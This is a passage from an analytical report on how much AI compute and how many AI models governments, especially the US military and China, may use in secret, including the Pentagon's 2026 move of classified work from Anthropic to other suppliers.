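| Epoch's chip owners | Private, as Amazon's | Not covered; only the hardware counts |
| Epoch's data centers | Private, if a site is listed | Not covered |
| TOP500 | Absent unless Amazon submits a machine | Not covered |
| OECD.AI's cloud map | Classified regions absent | Not covered |
| Notable models | Not covered | "Industry", with no sign of the military user |
| US contract database | Unclassified orders only | Unclassified contracts only |

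Microsoft's machine in Iowa for US intelligence agencies, which Epoch labels private, is an existing example.

It is hard to estimate a useful upper limit on classified government use. Governments could in theory have used any of the roughly 10 million H100 equivalents that ran for someone other than the five leading AI developers at the end of 2025, but most of that capacity was evidently used for commercial work.

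Spending gives a better limit. At $2 per chip-hour, renting one million H100s for a year costs $17.5 billion. US agencies published $810 million in AI contracts and prototype agreements for 2024, enough to rent only about 46,000 H100s for a year even if all of it went to chips. Secret budgets could pay for several times as many, but renting a million would take more than 20 times the published total, and secure facilities probably cost more than ordinary ones.

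This limit fails if a government pays in some other way or orders a company to reserve capacity. The second possibility matters most for China, where the state has more power over companies. The upper limit of 22% already allows for it there by counting everything in China as state-owned, but doesn't allow for it with American companies.

### Company models on classified networks

The US military's use of company models is unusually well documented, partly because of a public dispute. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI for national security missions. Anthropic's Claude was then one of the few company models available for classified work, mostly through Maven, a military platform from the software company Palantir. *The Pentagon just signed AI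 deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* (TechSpot) says that the military used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply chain risk. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and Reflection AI to put their technology on its classified networks. It later added Oracle, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

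By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", and his answer was to buy from more companies (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he was not a neutral source, because Anthropic was challenging the Pentagon in court.

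The military can have access to a company's model and still be behind the company's other customers. Newer AI suppliers said the Pentagon had cut the time it takes to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks from at least 18 months to less than three, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The best score on Epoch's capability index rises by about 14 points a year, so an 18-month delay would put the military 21 points behind, and a three-month delay between three and four. The best Chinese models are about eight points behind the best score. The comparison is rough, because a supplier already on the network may be able to update its model faster.

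Unclassified systems have had similar problems. The Pentagon's main platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users after five months, and it added a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Yet one official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Counting the military as having ChatGPT would miss this difference.

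### Secret models need fewer chips

A limit on how many chips a state could hide only weakly limits the models it could train. A.X K1, a language model that South Korea's government supported with grants, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could do that in two months. It would cost tens of millions of dollars and look ordinary from above. The model would be far behind the frontier in general ability, but an agency might not need a better one. A model trained to sort radio signals or recognize ships in radar images can be small, and the agency's classified data may matter more than the number of chips.

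Modifying a company's model takes even less compute. TechSpot notes that the agreement with Nvidia covers its Nemotron models, which outsiders can inspect and adapt for military uses. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* reports on two versions for the armed forces, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. If an agency trained one of these models further on secret data, the result could be the best in the world at a particular task, but Epoch's list would show only the company's original model.

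China's military also buys models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* finds from procurement documents that the military is acquiring advanced American chips, as well as AI models trained on American computing power or on the outputs of American models. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can reproduce some of its abilities for much less than the original cost.

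### Do agencies buy AI or build it?

The Pentagon's behavior in 2026 is the best evidence that agencies mostly buy their general-purpose AI. The Pentagon could have replaced Claude with its own model if it had one as good. Instead, it signed agreements with eight companies and took months to move its work. Republic World reports that staff were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools because they thought the alternatives were worse. It was also unclear in May whether the Pentagon had access to the preview of Mythos, then Anthropic's most advanced model, which other public and private organizations were already using.

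This evidence could miss a very secret program that serves a few hundred analysts, because the officials who run Maven might not know about it or be allowed to use it. Michael's remark about relying on one model describes the Pentagon's ordinary systems and may not apply to every intelligence agency. Outsiders know even less about other countries, as LineShine's late appearance on the TOP500 showed.

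A state could hide a small model much more easily than a large one. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, and to keep up with companies, a state would have to replace those chips every few years and hire researchers whom the companies also want. Many people would have to keep the project secret. A specialized model, or a modified copy of a company's model, needs none of this, and no public source would reveal it. Several governments probably have such models already, but no one outside those governments can say how many there are or how good they are.
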